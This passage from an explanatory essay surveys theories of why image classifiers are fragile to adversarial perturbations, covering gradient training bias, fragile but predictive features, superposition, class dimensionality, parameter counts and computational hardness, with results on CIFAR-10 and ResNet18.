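| Perturbation that changes the answer | At least 50 | About 2.8 |

An adversary can fool the fragile network on a positive input by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative inputs. Each of the 5,000 negative neurons then outputs 0.0004. Together they contribute −2, so the output falls from 1 to −1. The same change does not affect the robust network, because its negative neurons stay below their thresholds.

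Gradient training tends towards solutions like the fragile one because their weights are smaller. For the usual loss functions, once a network fits all its training data, further training in very small steps moves it towards a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights at a given margin. For a linear classifier, a large margin relative to the weights makes it robust. But Vardi and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training inputs, every solution that satisfies those first-order conditions is fragile.

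With m training inputs, a perturbation of order √(d/m) is enough to change the network's output, though a robust network would withstand one of order √d. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for negative inputs, works on every training input and on every network that training might reach. This fits the observations that one perturbation often fools a network on many images and that perturbations made for one network often fool others.

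The theorem covers only small training sets, with at most about √d examples if the inputs are random. In experiments with up to d^1.5 examples, Vardi and colleagues found that a single small perturbation still changed the answer on at least 92% of the training inputs.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a similar result for d-dimensional data with k clusters, some positive and some negative. The cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of length √d. Gradient descent gives each hidden neuron roughly the average of all the centres in one class. This network is accurate, but an adversary can fool it with a perturbation of order √(d/k), whereas a network with a separate neuron for each cluster withstands perturbations of order √d. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, these sizes are about 18 and 55, ignoring constants.

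Li and colleagues also proved that the same training method finds a robust network if each input is labeled with its cluster. They saw a similar effect on real images. When they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, networks trained on all ten labels resisted attacks on the two-group task better than networks trained on only the two group labels.

The clusters are also easy to find without extra labels, because two inputs from the same cluster are typically about 78 apart in this example, and two from different clusters about 111. An efficient algorithm can therefore learn the task robustly, and the fragility comes entirely from the training method. If the same were true of photographs, a better objective or better labels could make networks robust without much more computation. No such change will be enough if robust learning is intractable.

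### Features that are predictive but fragile

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial inputs to the data rather than to a fault in training. As Ilyas explained to Communications of the ACM, a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, so it is a robust feature. A very faint pattern may also reveal the class, but an adversary can easily hide it or replace it with the pattern of another class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so the model learns to use both kinds of feature.

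Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes:

- Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
- Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
- Label the changed image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people.
- Train a new network on many such images, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

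The new training labels look random to a person, but the second network still classified about 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cat pictures. If they had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real cats.

In another version, the images in each class received the label of the next class in a fixed order, so visible features such as ears indicated the wrong label. The new network still did much better than guessing on unaltered images.

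This is strong evidence that networks use features that are predictive but fragile. It explains why ordinary training produces fragile classifiers, but not why adversarial training, which penalises the use of fragile features, still falls well short of human robustness.

### More features than neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial inputs to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer with 20 neurons can represent 100 features if only a few of them occur at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron outputs, and 100 directions can't all be perpendicular in a 20-dimensional space. Activating one feature therefore slightly activates others, which does little harm on ordinary inputs. But an adversary can activate many features a little,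 so that their small effects on one target feature add up.

Gorton and Lewis studied superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons, by training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. The more features a network represented, the more an attack could distort its output, and adversarial training reduced the number of features. Nobody can measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image network, so they used a second network to break its neuron outputs down into separate features. This second network worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, which suggests that they have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from about 126 to 351.

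The evidence from ResNet18 indicates that making a network robust reduces superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether reducing superposition improves robustness, because they had no way to reduce it in a real network. They consider superposition a major factor in adversarial vulnerability, and possibly the primary one.

Superposition can't be the only explanation. The fragile network in Vardi and colleagues' example has one neuron for each input direction, and the neurons' weight vectors are all perpendicular to each other, so it has no superposition. The linear classifier that confuses 3s and 7s has no hidden neurons.

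### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are fragile because each class takes up too much of the space of possible inputs. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a given class, and repeated this many times. They measured how many directions the resulting images varied in, on a scale from 1 (all the variation lies along one line) to 3,072 (the variation is equal in every direction of a CIFAR-10 image).

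The measured dimension was about 3,060 for an ordinary network, but only about 10, or about 20 by another measure, for real photographs of one class. If nearly every direction contains images that the network would call a cat, any picture of a dog is probably close to one of them. In a toy model where the class is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid extends into more dimensions.

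Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had classes of lower dimension, though even the most robust had classes of around 250 dimensions. In the most robust networks, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while almost all other samples looked like noise.

The correlation is clear, but the high measured dimension may partly be a result of fragility rather than its cause. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change makes it classify the image as a cat, the final image is still almost entirely the original noise, so the measured dimension is high. A more convincing test would train networks directly for low-dimensional classes and check whether they become robust. If that worked with little computation, it would also refute the hardness explanation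 for the task.

### The number of parameters

A network may also be too small to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit n points with noisy labels in d dimensions. About n parameters are usually enough to fit the labels, but about n · d are needed to fit them smoothly, so that the output changes only slowly as the input moves. If a network with p parameters fits the labels, its steepest slope is at least about √(nd/p), ignoring constants and logarithms.

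The proof again relies on concentration of measure. In high dimension, a smooth function has almost the same value at nearly all random inputs, so a function with slope at most L has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of matching random label noise at n points. A network with p parameters can represent only about e^p essentially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

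For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million parameters. The number is lower if photographs effectively vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions. The bound might explain why small networks are fragile, and it predicts that larger ones can be less fragile.

Sufficient size is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it, and two findings suggest that size isn't the main obstacle. Vardi and colleagues varied the width of their networks from 100 to 8,000 neurons, and the size of the perturbation needed to fool them hardly changed. The widest networks could easily have contained a robust network with one neuron per training example, but training didn't produce one. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous robustness record with a much smaller network.

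### Which explanations can hold together with hardness

Concentration of measure and a shortage of data each exclude hardness on the same task, because even unlimited computing time would not help.

Fragile features and computational hardness can both be part of the same explanation. In the hidden-subspace task of 2018, the added coordinate is a fragile feature that is easy to learn, and the secret directions provide robust features that are hard to learn. A trained classifier relies on the fragile feature, and hardness explains why it doesn't find the robust ones.

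The relabelled-data experiment would therefore probably succeed on that task too. Fooling the ordinary classifier means changing the added coordinate to match the new label. A second classifier trained on the changed inputs would learn to use that coordinate and would classify unaltered inputs correctly. So we can't infer from the experiment's success on CIFAR-10 whether robust features of photographs are hard to learn.

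Computational hardness could also play a role in the account based on dimension. A classifier that reads only the added coordinate assigns about half of all possible inputs to each class, so its classes extend in every direction. A classifier with low-dimensional classes might exist but be intractable to find. Superposition could persist because the robust arrangement of features is hard to find. A robust network could also be both very large and hard to train.

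Training bias is an alternative to hardness only when some other efficient method finds a robust classifier, as one does for the clusters and the spheres. On the hidden-subspace task, gradient descent would also produce a fragile classifier, but so would every other efficient SQ learner. Showing that gradient descent tends to produce fragile networks on photographs would therefore not rule out hardness unless someone also found an efficient method that avoids them.
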